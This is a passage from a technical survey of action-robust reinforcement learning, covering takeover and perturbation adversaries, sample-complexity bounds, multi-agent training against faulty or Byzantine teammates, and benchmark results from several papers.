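Tessler and colleagues apply adversarial training to the takeover and perturbation models. They start from DDPG, a method for continuous actions that trains two networks. The actor maps each state to an action, and the critic estimates Q(s, a), the value of executing action a in state s. The critic learns from targets similar to those in Q-learning, and the actor adjusts its actions to raise the critic's estimate. Action-robust DDPG adds an adversary network, which also maps each state to an action but adjusts it to lower the same critic's estimate.

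Let μ(s) be the actor's action and ν(s) the adversary's. In the takeover model, the critic's target is

r + γ [(1 − κ) Q(s′, μ(s′)) + κ Q(s′, ν(s′))]

This is the target of Q(κ), with the two networks' actions in place of the maximum and minimum. In the perturbation model, the target uses the value of the blended action:

r + γ Q(s′, (1 − α) μ(s′) + α ν(s′))

To train the other two networks, we need to know how the expected return J changes with the actor's parameters θ and the adversary's parameters φ. For the takeover model, Tessler and colleagues derive

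∇_θ J = (1 − κ) × the average of ∇_θ μ(s) ∇_a Q(s, a) at a = μ(s)

∇_φ J = κ × the average of ∇_φ ν(s) ∇_a Q(s, a) at a = ν(s)

Both gradients are averaged over the states the two players reach together, and each multiplies the effect of the parameters on the action by the effect of the action on the value. The actor ascends its gradient, and the adversary descends its own. Neither formula contains the other player's action, just as the takeover equation separates into a maximum and a minimum. The players affect each other only through the critic, whose values include the risk of later takeovers. In the perturbation model, α replaces κ and both gradients evaluate ∇_a Q at the blended action, so the best adjustment for one player depends directly on the other's action.

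During training, the simulator executes the actor's action with probability 1 − κ and the adversary's otherwise. In the perturbation model, it executes a blend of the two instead. Any exploration noise is added in either case. The learner stores the executed action with the reward and the next state. The actor and critic then take N gradient steps for each gradient step the adversary takes.

This imitates the soft policy iteration described earlier, in which the agent finds its best reply before each small change in the adversary's policy. But N gradient steps only approximate a best reply, and the critic's estimates contain errors, so the convergence proof no longer applies. The perturbation version also uses a deterministic actor, although the best policy may have to randomise, as in the obstacle example. Tessler and colleagues call the perturbation version a heuristic, and they call both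 versions heuristics once neural networks approximate the values.

*Neetyabhas* (2026), a framework for simulating public policy, also combines the perturbation model with neural networks and notes that no theoretical bounds exist for this combination. In the framework, the adversary's part of the action represents people who defy the policymaker's directive, for example by breaking a lockdown. A blend describes partial compliance naturally, but the worst case assumes that these people do whatever causes the most harm.

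### The 2019 experiments

Tessler and colleagues chose their settings on the MuJoCo hopper. They tried values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 for κ and α, several ratios of actor steps to adversary steps, and training with and without exploration noise. They trained each combination with five random seeds and tested the final policies over 100 episodes. These tests had no adversary, but the robot's mass differed from its training value.

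The takeover method performed best with κ between 0.1 and 0.15. The perturbation method often did about as well, but its results showed no clear pattern and could shift drastically with small changes in the settings. For the other tasks, Tessler and colleagues set κ and α to 0.1. They used ten actor steps per adversary step in the takeover method and one in the perturbation method.

With these settings, both methods did better than ordinary DDPG on most tasks, including when nothing disturbed the robot. The robustness tests changed the robot's mass or replaced some of its actions with random ones, so they measure how well adversarial training prepares an agent for modelling errors and random faults, rather than for the worst-case adversary of the theory.

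The takeover method did worse than ordinary DDPG on InvertedPendulum. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen for the hopper may not suit this task, or that the adversary was strong enough to keep the agent from learning to balance the pole. RARL and plain TRPO both reached a return of 1,000 on InvertedPendulum, but RARL's adversary applied a limited force of its own, while a takeover gives the adversary full control of the cart for a step.

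In another experiment, Tessler and colleagues gave the adversary more gradient steps than the actor. They expected the same performance, because the maximum and minimum can be taken in either order in the takeover model, but the agent did worse. They note that the actor received fewer updates, since the total number of steps stayed the same, and that a faster adversary may make training settle on a poor solution sooner. The result shows that the order and number of updates matter when neither player fully optimises its policy. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the value when both players play optimally.

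### Guarantees for tabular learning

Liu and colleagues prove how much experience a learner needs in the takeover model when the problem is small enough to store in a table. They consider S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps each, with every reward between 0 and 1. Their main algorithm, ARRLC, keeps two estimates of each action value, one deliberately too high and the other too low. These start at the highest and lowest possible values and move closer together as the learner gains experience.

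In each state, the agent chooses the action with the highest optimistic value estimate, and a simulated adversary chooses the one with the lowest pessimistic estimate. The algorithm executes the agent's choice with probability 1 − κ and the adversary's with probability κ. After each episode, it updates its estimates of the rewards and transition probabilities, then recomputes all values by working backwards from the last step. Using these estimates leads the agent to try actions that might be good and the adversary to try actions that might be harmful.

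With high probability, the best achievable worst-case return is at most the optimistic estimate of the start state's value, and the current policy's worst-case return is at least the pessimistic estimate. The gap between the two estimates therefore serves as a certificate, an upper bound on how far the policy is from optimal. ARRLC returns the policy with the smallest gap.

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of episodes that ARRLC needs to come within c of the best worst-case return is

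SAH³/c² + S²AH³/c

Its regret over K episodes is at most

√(SAH³K) + S²AH³

Regret here is the total shortfall in worst-case return of the policies the algorithm proposes, not the reward lost to simulated takeovers during training.

When κ = 0, the problem is an ordinary MDP, for which every algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/c² episodes. An algorithm that works for all κ therefore cannot improve on the first term by more than logarithmic factors. The problem can be easier at other values of κ. At κ = 1, for example, the agent's choices have no effect, so every policy is already optimal.

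The first term is larger only when c is below 1/S. Liu and colleagues give the condition as c ≤ H/S, which does not follow from their formula. For a problem the size of the Cliff Walking grid, with 48 cells, four moves and H = 100, reaching c = 1/48 would take about 4 × 10¹¹ episodes by the first term alone. The bound is therefore useful for comparing algorithms but of little use for predicting actual training times. Liu and colleagues compare it with the bounds of two algorithms for general zero-sum Markov games, which are larger by factors of A and H² (4 and 10,000 on this grid).

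The second algorithm, AR-UCBH, updates action values directly without estimating transition probabilities, which saves memory. It needs on the order of SAH⁵/c² episodes when c is small, and its regret is at most √(SAH⁵K) + SAH², again up to logarithmic factors. Because it updates only the states it visits, its estimates improve more slowly and less steadily. It therefore keeps its previous policy in a state if the new one has a worse lower bound.

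Both algorithms require the value of κ and observations of the state, the reward and the executed action. In a simulator without faults, the executed action is available because the learner generates the takeovers itself. The guarantees do not cover learning on real equipment that replaces commands without reporting it.

Liu and colleagues trained ARRLC with κ = 0.2 on Cliff Walking and InvertedPendulum, then tested it with random replacements and with a fixed adversary. The fixed adversary always moved the agent down towards the cliff in Cliff Walking and pushed the cart left with a force of 0.5 newtons in InvertedPendulum. The InvertedPendulum adversary is weak, because a push to the left helps whenever the cart needs to go left. Overall, ARRLC earned much more reward than a similar algorithm that ignored faults, and it learned faster than the robust method of Klima and colleagues.

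### Finding the worst perturbation without a second network

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, avoid training an adversary network. In their model, the adversary adds a perturbation δ to the agent's action at every step, and no component of δ may exceed a bound β. In the model of Tessler and colleagues, by contrast, the executed action is (1 − α)a + αb, which differs from the agent's action a by α(b − a), so the possible change depends on a.

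For a fixed policy π, Nie and colleagues define the value of an action under the worst later perturbations as

Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) min_δ [the average of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) over actions a′ drawn from π]

This equation has exactly one solution for each policy, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to that solution. The agent then changes its policy to maximise its value under the worst δ. Nie and colleagues prove that no such change makes the policy worse and that alternating the two steps converges to an optimal policy.

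With neural networks, the algorithm starts from the agent's action and takes several gradient steps that lower Q_adv, keeping each component of δ within the bound. This finds the worst δ only approximately, but the designer does not have to train a second policy and balance its learning speed against the agent's.

Nie and colleagues combine the method with TD3, an improved version of DDPG, and with PPO, a successor to TRPO. The TD3 version, OA-TD3, works as follows:

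1. The agent acts with ordinary exploration noise and no adversary, and stores the results.
2. Two ordinary critics learn the value without attacks, and a third learns Q_adv.
3. The actor increases a weighted sum of an ordinary value and Q_adv, with weight ω on the first.
4. If the two gradients conflict, the algorithm removes from each the part that works against the other.

For example, suppose the ordinary critic's gradient is (1, 0) and the robust critic's is (−1, 1). A step along their average, (0, 0.5), does not improve the ordinary critic's value. Step 4 changes the gradients to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and a step along their new average, (0.25, 0.75), improves both critics' values.

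The PPO version, OA-PPO, uses a stochastic policy, so it matters whether the adversary picks δ before or after the agent draws its action. In the equation for Q_adv, the adversary picks δ first, but the policy update finds a separate δ for each drawn action. The update therefore trains the agent against a stronger adversary than the one in the proof. In the obstacle example, the agent could guarantee 0.8 against the weaker adversary but only 0.6 against the stronger one.

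Nie and colleagues trained each method with at least ten random seeds and tuned β between 0.1 and 0.3 and ω between 0.4 and 0.6 for each task. For their strongest attack, they trained a separate Q_adv for each finished policy and used it to choose the perturbations. The table gives average returns with no attack and under this one. For the two methods of Tessler and colleagues, Nie and colleagues report only the higher-scoring one in each test.

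| Training method (no attack / strongest attack) | Ant | Walker | Hopper | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 5,548 / 719 | 3,953 / 740 | 3,155 / 621 | 9,745 / 2,941 |
| TD3 with random action noise | 5,330 / 2,130 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,887 / 778 | 11,167 / 2,902 |
| Takeover or perturbation training | 705 / 56 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 2,865 / 806 | 1,461 / 676 |
| OA-TD3 without step 4 | 5,587 / 2,127 | 4,227 / 1,068 | 3,073 / 812 | 10,458 / 2,954 |
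| OA-TD3 | 6,228 / 2,853 | 4,725 / 1,172 | 3,618 / 914 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

OA-TD3 has the highest average in every column, but on the attacked walker its lead over TD3 with random noise is much smaller than the standard errors, which exceed 300 points. Without step 4, its results under the strongest attack are almost the same as those of TD3 with random noise, so most of its advantage over this much simpler method depends on how it combines the gradients.

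OA-PPO also earned higher average returns than PPO under the strongest attack, with 523 versus −114 on the ant, 1,936 versus 1,319 on the walker and 2,575 versus 1,473 on the hopper.

The older methods did much worse here than in 2019. They protected the walker and the hopper better than plain TD3 under the strongest attack, but lost most of the return on the ant and the half-cheetah even without an attack. Nie and colleagues describe such losses as common when an agent trains alongside an attacker. The comparison was also harder than in 2019, because TD3 is a stronger baseline than DDPG, which Tessler and colleagues used. The older methods are sensitive to their settings too, so tuning may explain part of the gap.

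### Does training against an adversary help when no fault occurs?

If training always found the best policy, preparing for faults could never increase the return when every command works, because no policy beats the optimal policy of the ordinary MDP. On the ledge, for example, if no command fails, taking the long route only wastes moves. Any benefit without faults must therefore come from helping an imperfect learner find a better policy.

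The RARL results fit this explanation. Without disturbances, RARL had a higher average return than TRPO over the 50 policies on all four movement tasks. Pinto and colleagues also compared only the best policy from each method. In that comparison, RARL scored higher on the half-cheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and the walker (5,854 against 5,418), but slightly lower on the swimmer and the hopper. On those two tasks, the adversary seems to have prevented poor training runs without improving the best ones.

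Tessler and colleagues considered two ways an adversary might help. The changed training target may act as regularisation by favouring policies that do not rely on very precise actions, or the adversary's interventions may take the agent to states it would not otherwise have explored. To separate these effects, they kept the changed target but collected the data without the adversary. The perturbation method kept most of its advantage, which suggests a regularising effect. The takeover method helped only with the adversary's data, but with that data it outperformed the baseline even without added exploration noise.

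The difference may come from what the critic has to estimate. A perturbation with α = 0.1 stays close to the agent's own action, where ordinary exploration provides data. A takeover can execute any action, and without the adversary the training data may never include the results of the most harmful ones. The experiment did not test the adversary's data with an ordinary target, so it does not show whether exploration alone would be enough for the takeover method.

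Nie and colleagues' results are further evidence for regularisation. OA-TD3 collects its data without an adversary, yet its return was higher than TD3's on all four tasks when nothing went wrong. Without step 4, its return was slightly higher than TD3's on the ant, moderately higher on the walker and half-cheetah, and lower on the hopper, so pessimism about later actions does not explain the whole gain. Random action noise, which adds exploration but no pessimism, raised TD3's return on the half-cheetah from 9,745 to 11,167 and lowered it on the other three tasks.

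## Teams in which one member may fail

An agent that may lose control can protect itself by avoiding states where a failure would do great harm. In a team, the members who still have control can also compensate for the one who has lost it. How well they compensate depends on when they learn of the failure.

### Lift or brace

Two agents are moving a heavy load. Each can lift or brace, and both receive the same reward:

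| | Agent 2 lifts | Agent 2 braces |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 lifts** | 10 | 5 |
| **Agent 1 braces** | −20 | 4 |

The task lasts one step. An adversary takes over agent 1 with probability κ = 0.2, while agent 2 always keeps control.

Without faults, both agents should lift. If they keep to this plan, the adversary makes agent 1 brace whenever it takes over, and the expected reward is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. If agent 2 always braces, the expected reward is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8. If an alarm signals each takeover before agent 2 acts, agent 2 can brace only when needed, and the expected reward rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. The alarm does not have to reveal the adversary's action, because bracing guarantees at least 4 and lifting may lead to −20. An alarm that misses half of the takeovers but never goes off by mistake still raises the expected reward to 6.4.

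With one agent, the takeover problem was easy because the agent's action and the adversary's action appeared in separate terms. In the team, if the agents intend a₁ and a₂ and the adversary would replace a₁ with b, the expected value is

(1 − κ) Q(s, a₁, a₂) + κ Q(s, b, a₂)

Agent 1's intended action a₁ still appears only in the first term, but a₂ appears in both. Agent 2 therefore cannot simply choose the best action for normal operation. If it has to act without knowing about the takeover, its best fixed action gives

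max_a₂ [(1 − κ) max_a₁ Q(s, a₁, a₂) + κ min_b Q(s, b, a₂)]

Lifting is worth 10 − 30κ to the team and bracing is worth 5 − κ, so agent 2 should brace once κ exceeds 5/29, or about 0.17. If a coin toss chose the replacement, the threshold would be about 0.34, so agent 2 should still lift at κ = 0.2. In games where the most harmful replacement depends on what agent 2 does, agent 2 may have to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors.

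Lifting is agent 1's best action whether its partner lifts (10 rather than −20) or braces (5 rather than 4). A single-agent model of agent 1, which treats agent 2 as part of the environment, therefore gives the correct action, but solving it cannot improve on the value of 4, because agent 2 would have to change its action. Solving a single-agent model of agent 2, with agent 1's faults in the transition probabilities, does produce the hedge. To reach 8.8, that model's state must also include the alarm.

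### Two-agent versions of Q(κ)

Klima and colleagues extended Q(κ), their learning rule for the takeover model, to two agents that share a reward and a table of joint action values. They assume an attacker controls each agent with probability κ/2 and never controls both at once. The 2018 and 2019 papers differ in what the other agent does during an attack.

In the 2018 version of Klima and colleagues, the agents first find the joint action (a₁*, a₂*) with the highest value in the table. The value of the next state is then

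(1 − κ) Q(s, a₁*, a₂*) + (κ/2) min_a₁ Q(s, a₁, a₂*) + (κ/2) min_a₂ Q(s, a₁*, a₂)

So the agent that keeps control carries on with the original plan. In 2019, Klima and colleagues used

(1 − κ) max_a₁ max_a₂ Q(s, a₁, a₂) + (κ/2) min_a₁ max_a₂ Q(s, a₁, a₂) + (κ/2) min_a₂ max_a₁ Q(s, a₁, a₂)

Here, the agent that keeps control chooses its best reply to the attack. If we direct all attacks at agent 1 in the lifting example, the 2018 formula gives 4 and the 2019 formula gives 8.8, while the value of the hedge is 4.8. The value of the best hedge lies between the two formulas' values because a partner who must commit in advance can always keep to the plan, and a partner who learns of the attack can always ignore that information. For a team without an alarm, the 2018 formula therefore gives a value that is too low, and the 2019 formula gives one that is too high.

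In the 2019 paper's formula, the partner's maximum is inside the attacker's minimum, so the partner moves last and knows which action the attacker has chosen. The paper instead describes this order as an all-knowing attacker moving last. The order makes no difference in the lifting example, but if the partner had to match the attacker's action to prevent an accident, the formula would assume that it always did.

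The two formulas also differ in whether learning is guaranteed to converge. Klima and colleagues prove that the 2019 version of Q(κ) converges for any fixed κ, because nested maxima and minima never enlarge the difference between two tables. The 2018 formula can enlarge it. In the lifting example, if the reward for lift-brace is raised from 5 to 9.99, the plan is still for both to lift, and the formula gives 4. If the reward is 10.01, the plan becomes lift-brace and the formula gives about 8.8, so a change of 0.02 in one entry changes the value by almost 5. Klima and colleagues also claim that the 2019 proof covers the two-agent version of Expected SARSA(κ), but that algorithm averages over the partner's actual policy, which can switch just as suddenly.

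The hedge formula has the required property, because a change of at most d in the table changes the bracket by at most d for every pair of actions. A learner could therefore compute the hedge with the same kind of guarantee, but it would have to choose the joint action with the highest value in the bracket, which is not always the one with the highest Q.

### Puddle World

Both papers test their algorithms on a grid with puddles, where two agents jointly steer one robot from the top left corner to the bottom right. In the 2018 grid, one agent chooses whether the robot moves right, and the other chooses whether it moves down. If both choose to move it, the robot goes diagonally. An attack changes one agent's part of the move, so a diagonal move may become a move right or down.

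Q(κ) learned longer paths as κ rose, with lengths of 10 at κ = 0, 13 at κ = 0.01, 15 at κ = 0.1 and 16 at κ = 0.3. The robot cannot move left or up, so it avoids cells to the left of a puddle but can safely pass close by on the right.

Klima and colleagues trained each algorithm for 50,000 episodes and tested it for another 50,000 with attacks, repeating this 100 times. They gave the algorithms the attack probability in advance. Q(κ) earned the most reward at attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.9, and Expected SARSA(κ) also did better than Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA. At 0.001, Q(κ) entered puddles more often than some of the other algorithms but still earned more, since it did not take long detours to avoid a very small risk. With κ fixed at 0.01, Q(κ) remained the best for actual attack probabilities up to 0.05.

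In the 2019 grid, one agent can also move the robot up, and the other can move it left or two cells to the right. The penalty for entering a puddle is 100 instead of 1,000, and the robot returns to the start. After training without attacks, Q(κ) did better than the other algorithms at every attack probability from 0.001 to 0.2. At 0.001, its path was the same length as Q-learning's but farther from the puddles. With κ set to 0.1, Q(κ) and Expected SARSA(κ) also did better than the algorithms without κ when the true attack probability was different. Their advantage was clearer than in Cliff Walking, which Klima and colleagues attribute to the larger choice of paths with different lengths and risks.

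These results show that planning for attacks helps a team choose a safer route, as it did for a single agent. They do not show which of the two formulas is better, because the grids and penalties also changed. None of the algorithms hedges within a step. Suppose the robot in the 2018 grid has a puddle directly below it and the best move is diagonal. If an attacker stops the agent that moves right, the robot falls in. The other agent could avoid this by waiting a step, so that the robot either moves right or stays put. Q(κ) never does this, because it always picks the joint action that is best if executed as intended, so it can only learn to stay away from such cells.

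### Choosing which failures to train on

With more agents, many failures are possible, but most do little harm. A team that trains under constant attack may also become too cautious. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes MARTA, a training method that looks for the most damaging failures. It adds two learners to a team of N agents. The Switcher decides when a failure occurs and which agent fails, and the Adversary controls the failed agent.

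Each training step works as follows:

1. The agents propose a joint action, and the Adversary proposes a replacement for each agent's part of it.
2. The Switcher sees both proposals and either does nothing or picks one agent to fail.
3. The environment executes the Adversary's action for the failed agent and the intended actions of all the others.

The Adversary tries to minimise the team's reward. The Switcher does too, but it incurs a penalty c for every step with a failure, so it should intervene only where the damage exceeds the penalty. A fault can continue for several steps until a random draw ends it. In a variant, MARTA-B, a fixed limit on the number of failures replaces the penalty. The state includes the number remaining, as in robust MDPs with limited faults.

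Mguni and colleagues base their theory on a value equation that we can write as

V(s) = min { max_a Q(s, a), c + min_i min_b max_a₋ᵢ Q(s, b, a₋ᵢ) }

Here a is the joint action, i is the agent that fails, b is its replacement action and a₋ᵢ are the actions of the others. The first term is the value without a failure, and the second is the value with the worst failure. In the lifting example, the second term is 4 + c if agent 1 fails and 5 + c if agent 2 fails. The Switcher therefore picks agent 1 if c is below 6 and does nothing if it is above 6. As c approaches zero, MARTA becomes training under constant attack.

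As in the 2019 version of Q(κ), the other agents' maximum is inside the minimum, so in the equation they can respond to the failure in the same step. In the training procedure, however, they have already proposed their actions when the Switcher chooses. Suppose c = 10. According to the equation, no failure occurs and the team earns 10. But if the Switcher sees both agents propose to lift, it gains by causing a failure, which lowers the reward from 10 to −20 at a cost of 10. Agent 2 would do better to brace. A failure would then lower the reward by only 1, so the Switcher would not cause one, and the team would earn 5.

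The main theorem is that the game has the same minimax value whether the team or the Switcher commits to its policy first. It assumes that the sequence of states is stationary and ergodic, meaning roughly that its long-run behaviour does not depend on where it starts. It also assumes that rewards have a finite average square, that every Switcher policy causes only finitely many failures, and that the Adversary always plays its best reply. Stationarity and ergodicity are hard to combine with the limit to finitely many failures. In a stationary, ergodic process with finitely many states, every state that occurs does so infinitely often, so a Switcher that intervenes in one of them will intervene infinitely often unless it has a budget.

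As with Q(κ), the proof shows that the equation has exactly one solution. It does not show that the order of commitment is irrelevant. In the lifting example with c = 10, a team that has to commit first cannot earn the 10 that the equation gives.

Mguni and colleagues also prove that learning converges with tables and with linear combinations of fixed features. In the linear case, the error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error possible with those features, or about seven times for γ = 0.99. They state that the guarantees do not extend to deep neural networks, which they use in all their experiments.

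### MARTA's results

The experiments add MARTA to QMIX and VDN, two methods that build a team's action value from a separate value for each agent. In Traffic Junction, agents must cross intersections without colliding. In Level-Based Foraging, several agents may have to work together to collect a piece of food. In SimpleTag, pursuers try to catch an evader, and in the StarCraft benchmark SMACv2, each agent controls one unit in a battle. At each step of a test, an agent fails with a fixed probability κ and then acts at random or tries to do harm. The table gives final returns averaged over three training runs.

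| Benchmark | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 | −48.2 | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| SimpleTag | 395 | 480 | 347 | 420 |
| StarCraft, 3 marines | 1.14 | 2.45 | 2.57 | 5.57 |
| StarCraft, 8 marines | 4.18 | 4.57 | 5.08 | 5.58 |
| StarCraft, mixed units | 4.87 | 6.08 | 6.05 | 7.31 |

QMIX and VDN were often tested under different fault settings, so the table does not show which performs better when failures occur. For example, κ was 0.2 for QMIX and 0.4 for VDN in Level-Based Foraging.

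MARTA raised the average return in every comparison, but some of the gains are uncertain. The largest, 116.7% for VDN with three marines, is over a baseline return of 2.57 with a standard deviation of 3.14. With eight marines, the improvements are about as large as the standard deviations. StarCraft returns in this benchmark normally have a maximum of 20, so the teams still performed poorly after MARTA doubled their scores. The improvements in SimpleTag are more convincing, at 21% for both methods with less variation between runs. In Traffic Junction, QMIX learned more slowly with MARTA but reached a higher final return.

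Other tests support selecting failures. In Traffic Junction, the Switcher mostly intervened at intersections and where agents enter or leave, and the trained team had fewer collisions. In SimpleTag, Mguni and colleagues replaced the Switcher with one that caused failures at random, and the team did much worse. They also added MARTA to MADDPG, a multi-agent version of DDPG. In SimpleTag, this combination did better than M3DDPG, which trains MADDPG agents against small worst-case changes in their teammates' actions.

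The Switcher and the Adversary exist only during training. According to Mguni and colleagues, the trained team therefore runs as fast as one trained without MARTA. But the team gets no signal when a member fails, so its members have to respond to failures using only what they observe.

### When nobody knows who is faulty

In the lifting example, agent 2 knew that only agent 1 could fail. In a larger team, the agents may not know which of them is faulty, or whether any is. Engineers call a failure "Byzantine" if the faulty component may do anything, including misleading the others. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) models this case as a game in which the players have incomplete information about each other.

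In a Bayesian adversarial robust decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (BARDec-POMDP), every agent receives a type at the start of each episode, which is 0 if it is healthy and 1 if an adversary controls it. At most one agent is faulty in the main setting. Types stay fixed throughout the episode, so the adversary controls the faulty agent at every step, whereas in the takeover model a new random draw at each step determines whether the adversary takes control. Agents do not see each other's types, so each one keeps a belief about them, as a single agent does about a hidden fault mode.

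Repeating the lifting task for ten steps shows the value of a belief about whether a teammate is faulty. Suppose agent 1 is faulty for the whole episode with probability 0.2, and agent 2 sees after each step what agent 1 did. The team's guaranteed expected total is 40 if agent 2 always lifts and 48 if it always braces. Agent 2 can instead lift until agent 1 first braces, and then brace for the remaining steps. The team then gets 100 if agent 1 is healthy. A faulty agent 1 does the most harm by bracing immediately, which gives −20 + 9 × 4 = 16. The guaranteed expectation is therefore 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 16 = 83.2, close to the 88 that the team could get if agent 2 knew agent 1's type from the start.

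If agent 2 braces on the first step and lifts only if agent 1 has lifted, the guarantee falls to 79.4, because a faulty agent 1 can lift once and then brace when agent 2 lifts. This precaution reduces the team's return by 5 if agent 1 is healthy and only delays the accident if agent 1 is faulty.

All this depends on the fault lasting. If an adversary took over agent 1 independently at each step, agent 2 would learn nothing about the next step from seeing agent 1 brace once. Without an alarm, agent 2 would do best to brace every time, for a total of 48.

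Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of equilibrium. In an *ex ante* equilibrium, agents weigh the possible types by their original probabilities, whatever they have seen since. In an *ex interim* equilibrium, they use their current beliefs. In both, a healthy agent chooses its action without knowing the types, so it hedges between them. Both versions of two-agent Q(κ) leave out this kind of hedging, which here uses a belief in place of κ. Li and colleagues prove that both equilibria exist when there are finitely many agents, states, observations and actions, although the agents may have to randomise.

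They also prove that, as time goes to infinity, the *ex interim* policy does at least as well as the *ex ante* one against the worst adversary. The proof relies on beliefs converging to the true types, but the other agents cannot identify an adversary that behaves exactly like a healthy agent. Such an adversary does no harm during the imitation, but the others will be unprepared when it stops. The theorem also does not cover the early steps of an episode, before the agents have learned much.

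### Learning whom to trust

An agent can update its belief by Bayes' rule only if it knows how its teammates and the adversary would act, and after training it does not. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the types from the agent's history, using the true types as labels during training. The agent's policy network takes both this estimate and the history as input. The adversary learns faster than the team, so it stays close to its best reply as the team's policy slowly changes. Under certain assumptions, this procedure converges with probability 1, but Li and colleagues leave open how much training it needs and whether it can reach a global optimum without restrictive conditions.

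Li and colleagues tested the method, EIR-MAPPO, in a small matrix game, in Level-Based Foraging and in a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. The baselines included MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and a robust version of MAPPO without the belief network. Another comparison used agents that knew the true types. They trained each method with five random seeds, then trained a new adversary against each agent in every team.

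Under these attacks, EIR-MAPPO did much better than the baselines and about as well as the agents that knew the true types. Without attacks, it did about as well as MAPPO. In StarCraft, a faulty unit could mislead teams trained with other methods. In one battle, it moved away from the fight and two healthy units followed, leaving one unit to face three enemies. In another, the faulty unit in a team without a belief network advanced as if to help. Two damaged units then retreated to draw the enemy away, and the enemy destroyed the weak unit they left behind. The EIR-MAPPO team ignored such moves, concentrated its fire and protected its damaged units.

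Li and colleagues also tested random actions, noisy observations and adversaries trained against other methods. Averaged over all the disturbances, EIR-MAPPO earned about 6% more reward than the baselines in the matrix game and in Level-Based Foraging, and 25% more in StarCraft. It coped well with noisy observations although it had never trained on them. Li and colleagues explain that false observations harm the team by changing an agent's actions, so training against bad actions helps with both.

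Mguni and colleagues compared MARTA with EIR-MAPPO in four environments. The two methods performed about equally well when the same agent could fail throughout. MARTA did better when any agent could fail at any step and the failures in testing differed from those in training. This fits the ten-step example, since a belief about which agent is faulty is of little use if the fault keeps moving between agents. The second test also violates EIR-MAPPO's assumption that types stay fixed, so it does not show that MARTA would do better against a persistent adversary.

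### Faulty teammates that do not want to do harm

A faulty teammate may also be less harmful than the worst case. Suppose a damaged agent 1 braces by mistake on 5% of steps. The team averages 8.5 per step if agent 2 lifts, but 4.95 if agent 2 braces because it expects the worst. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) criticise EIR-MAPPO on these grounds and propose a model in which the agents know neither which teammate is faulty nor what it is trying to do.

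The faulty agent may have any of infinitely many aims, so Kazari and Dán group its possible policies by severity. A policy's severity is how much it lowers the return of a team that cooperates as if nothing were wrong, on a scale from 0 for no harm to 1 for the most harm possible. In the lifting task, the team's average reward falls from 10 to −20 as agent 1 braces more often, so bracing on 5% of steps has a severity of 0.05. Their method, BATPAL, divides the scale into K equal intervals and trains the team against the worst policy in each. The team learns to estimate from its observations which agent is faulty and how severe the fault is.

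Grouping limits what the team can lose by preparing for the wrong policy. If the team knows that a fault is in the kth group and prepares for the worst policy in that group, it loses at most k/K of the difference between the best and worst returns, compared with the best reply to the actual fault. In the lifting task, this difference is 30, so the bound is 30 for every fault with one group, but 3 for faults in the mildest group with ten. This result assumes that the agents can observe the full state. To use it, they also have to identify the group, which is easier if policies in different groups behave differently. Kazari and Dán prove that two policies with very different severities must also differ in the actions they choose.

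In their experiments, BATPAL did better than existing robust methods against many kinds of attacks. Like Li and colleagues, they assume that the faulty agent and its aim stay the same for a whole episode, so neither model covers a fault that moves between agents.

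## Other players who respond to the fault

Players with their own aims may retaliate for a fault, exploit it or plan around it. A single-agent model can still give the right answer if it describes their responses correctly, and we can prove that it does in one case.

### When the other players can be averaged out

Consider a Markov game in which agent i is free to choose its policy, while each of the others follows a fixed policy that depends only on the current state. Let π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) be the probability that the others intend the joint action a₋ᵢ in state s, and let E(ã | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) be the probability that the joint action ã takes effect when agent i intends aᵢ and the others intend a₋ᵢ. Averaging over both gives

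Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ_a₋ᵢ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Σ_ã E(ã | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) P(s′ | s, ã)

The same averaging of agent i's reward gives Rᵢ(s, aᵢ).

Pᵢ and Rᵢ define an MDP with the same returns as the game. When play reaches state s and agent i intends aᵢ, the others draw their actions from π₋ᵢ(· | s), whatever happened earlier. The executed action depends only on s and the intended actions, and the next state depends only on s and the executed action. So after every history, the next state is s′ with probability Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ), and the expected reward is Rᵢ(s, aᵢ). Under any policy of agent i, including one that randomises or uses memory, each sequence of states and actions therefore has the same probability in the game and in the MDP, and the policy has the same expected return in both.

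An optimal policy of the MDP is therefore a best response to the other players, and agent i gains nothing by randomising its actions or basing them on the history of play. Garrido-Merchán states this result for games without faults.

Only one step of the proof relies on the other players' policies being fixed, the step where those players draw their actions "whatever happened earlier". That step fails if another player has memory, unless the state includes that memory or agent i's belief about it.

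A learning player can be treated as a player with a very large memory, such as a table of action values that it updates after every step. However, agent i rarely sees this table or knows the update rule. If agent i leaves the table out of its state, the transition probabilities it faces change as the other player learns, and Q-learning's convergence guarantee no longer applies.

Enlarging the state does not help against a player that inspects agent i's policy and re-plans whenever that policy changes, because the player's response depends on the whole policy. The supervisor who tested a policy in simulation caused the same difficulty for the same reason.

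### A partner who retaliates

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose player 1's move flips with probability κ = 0.01, while player 2's moves never fail. Both players see the executed moves.

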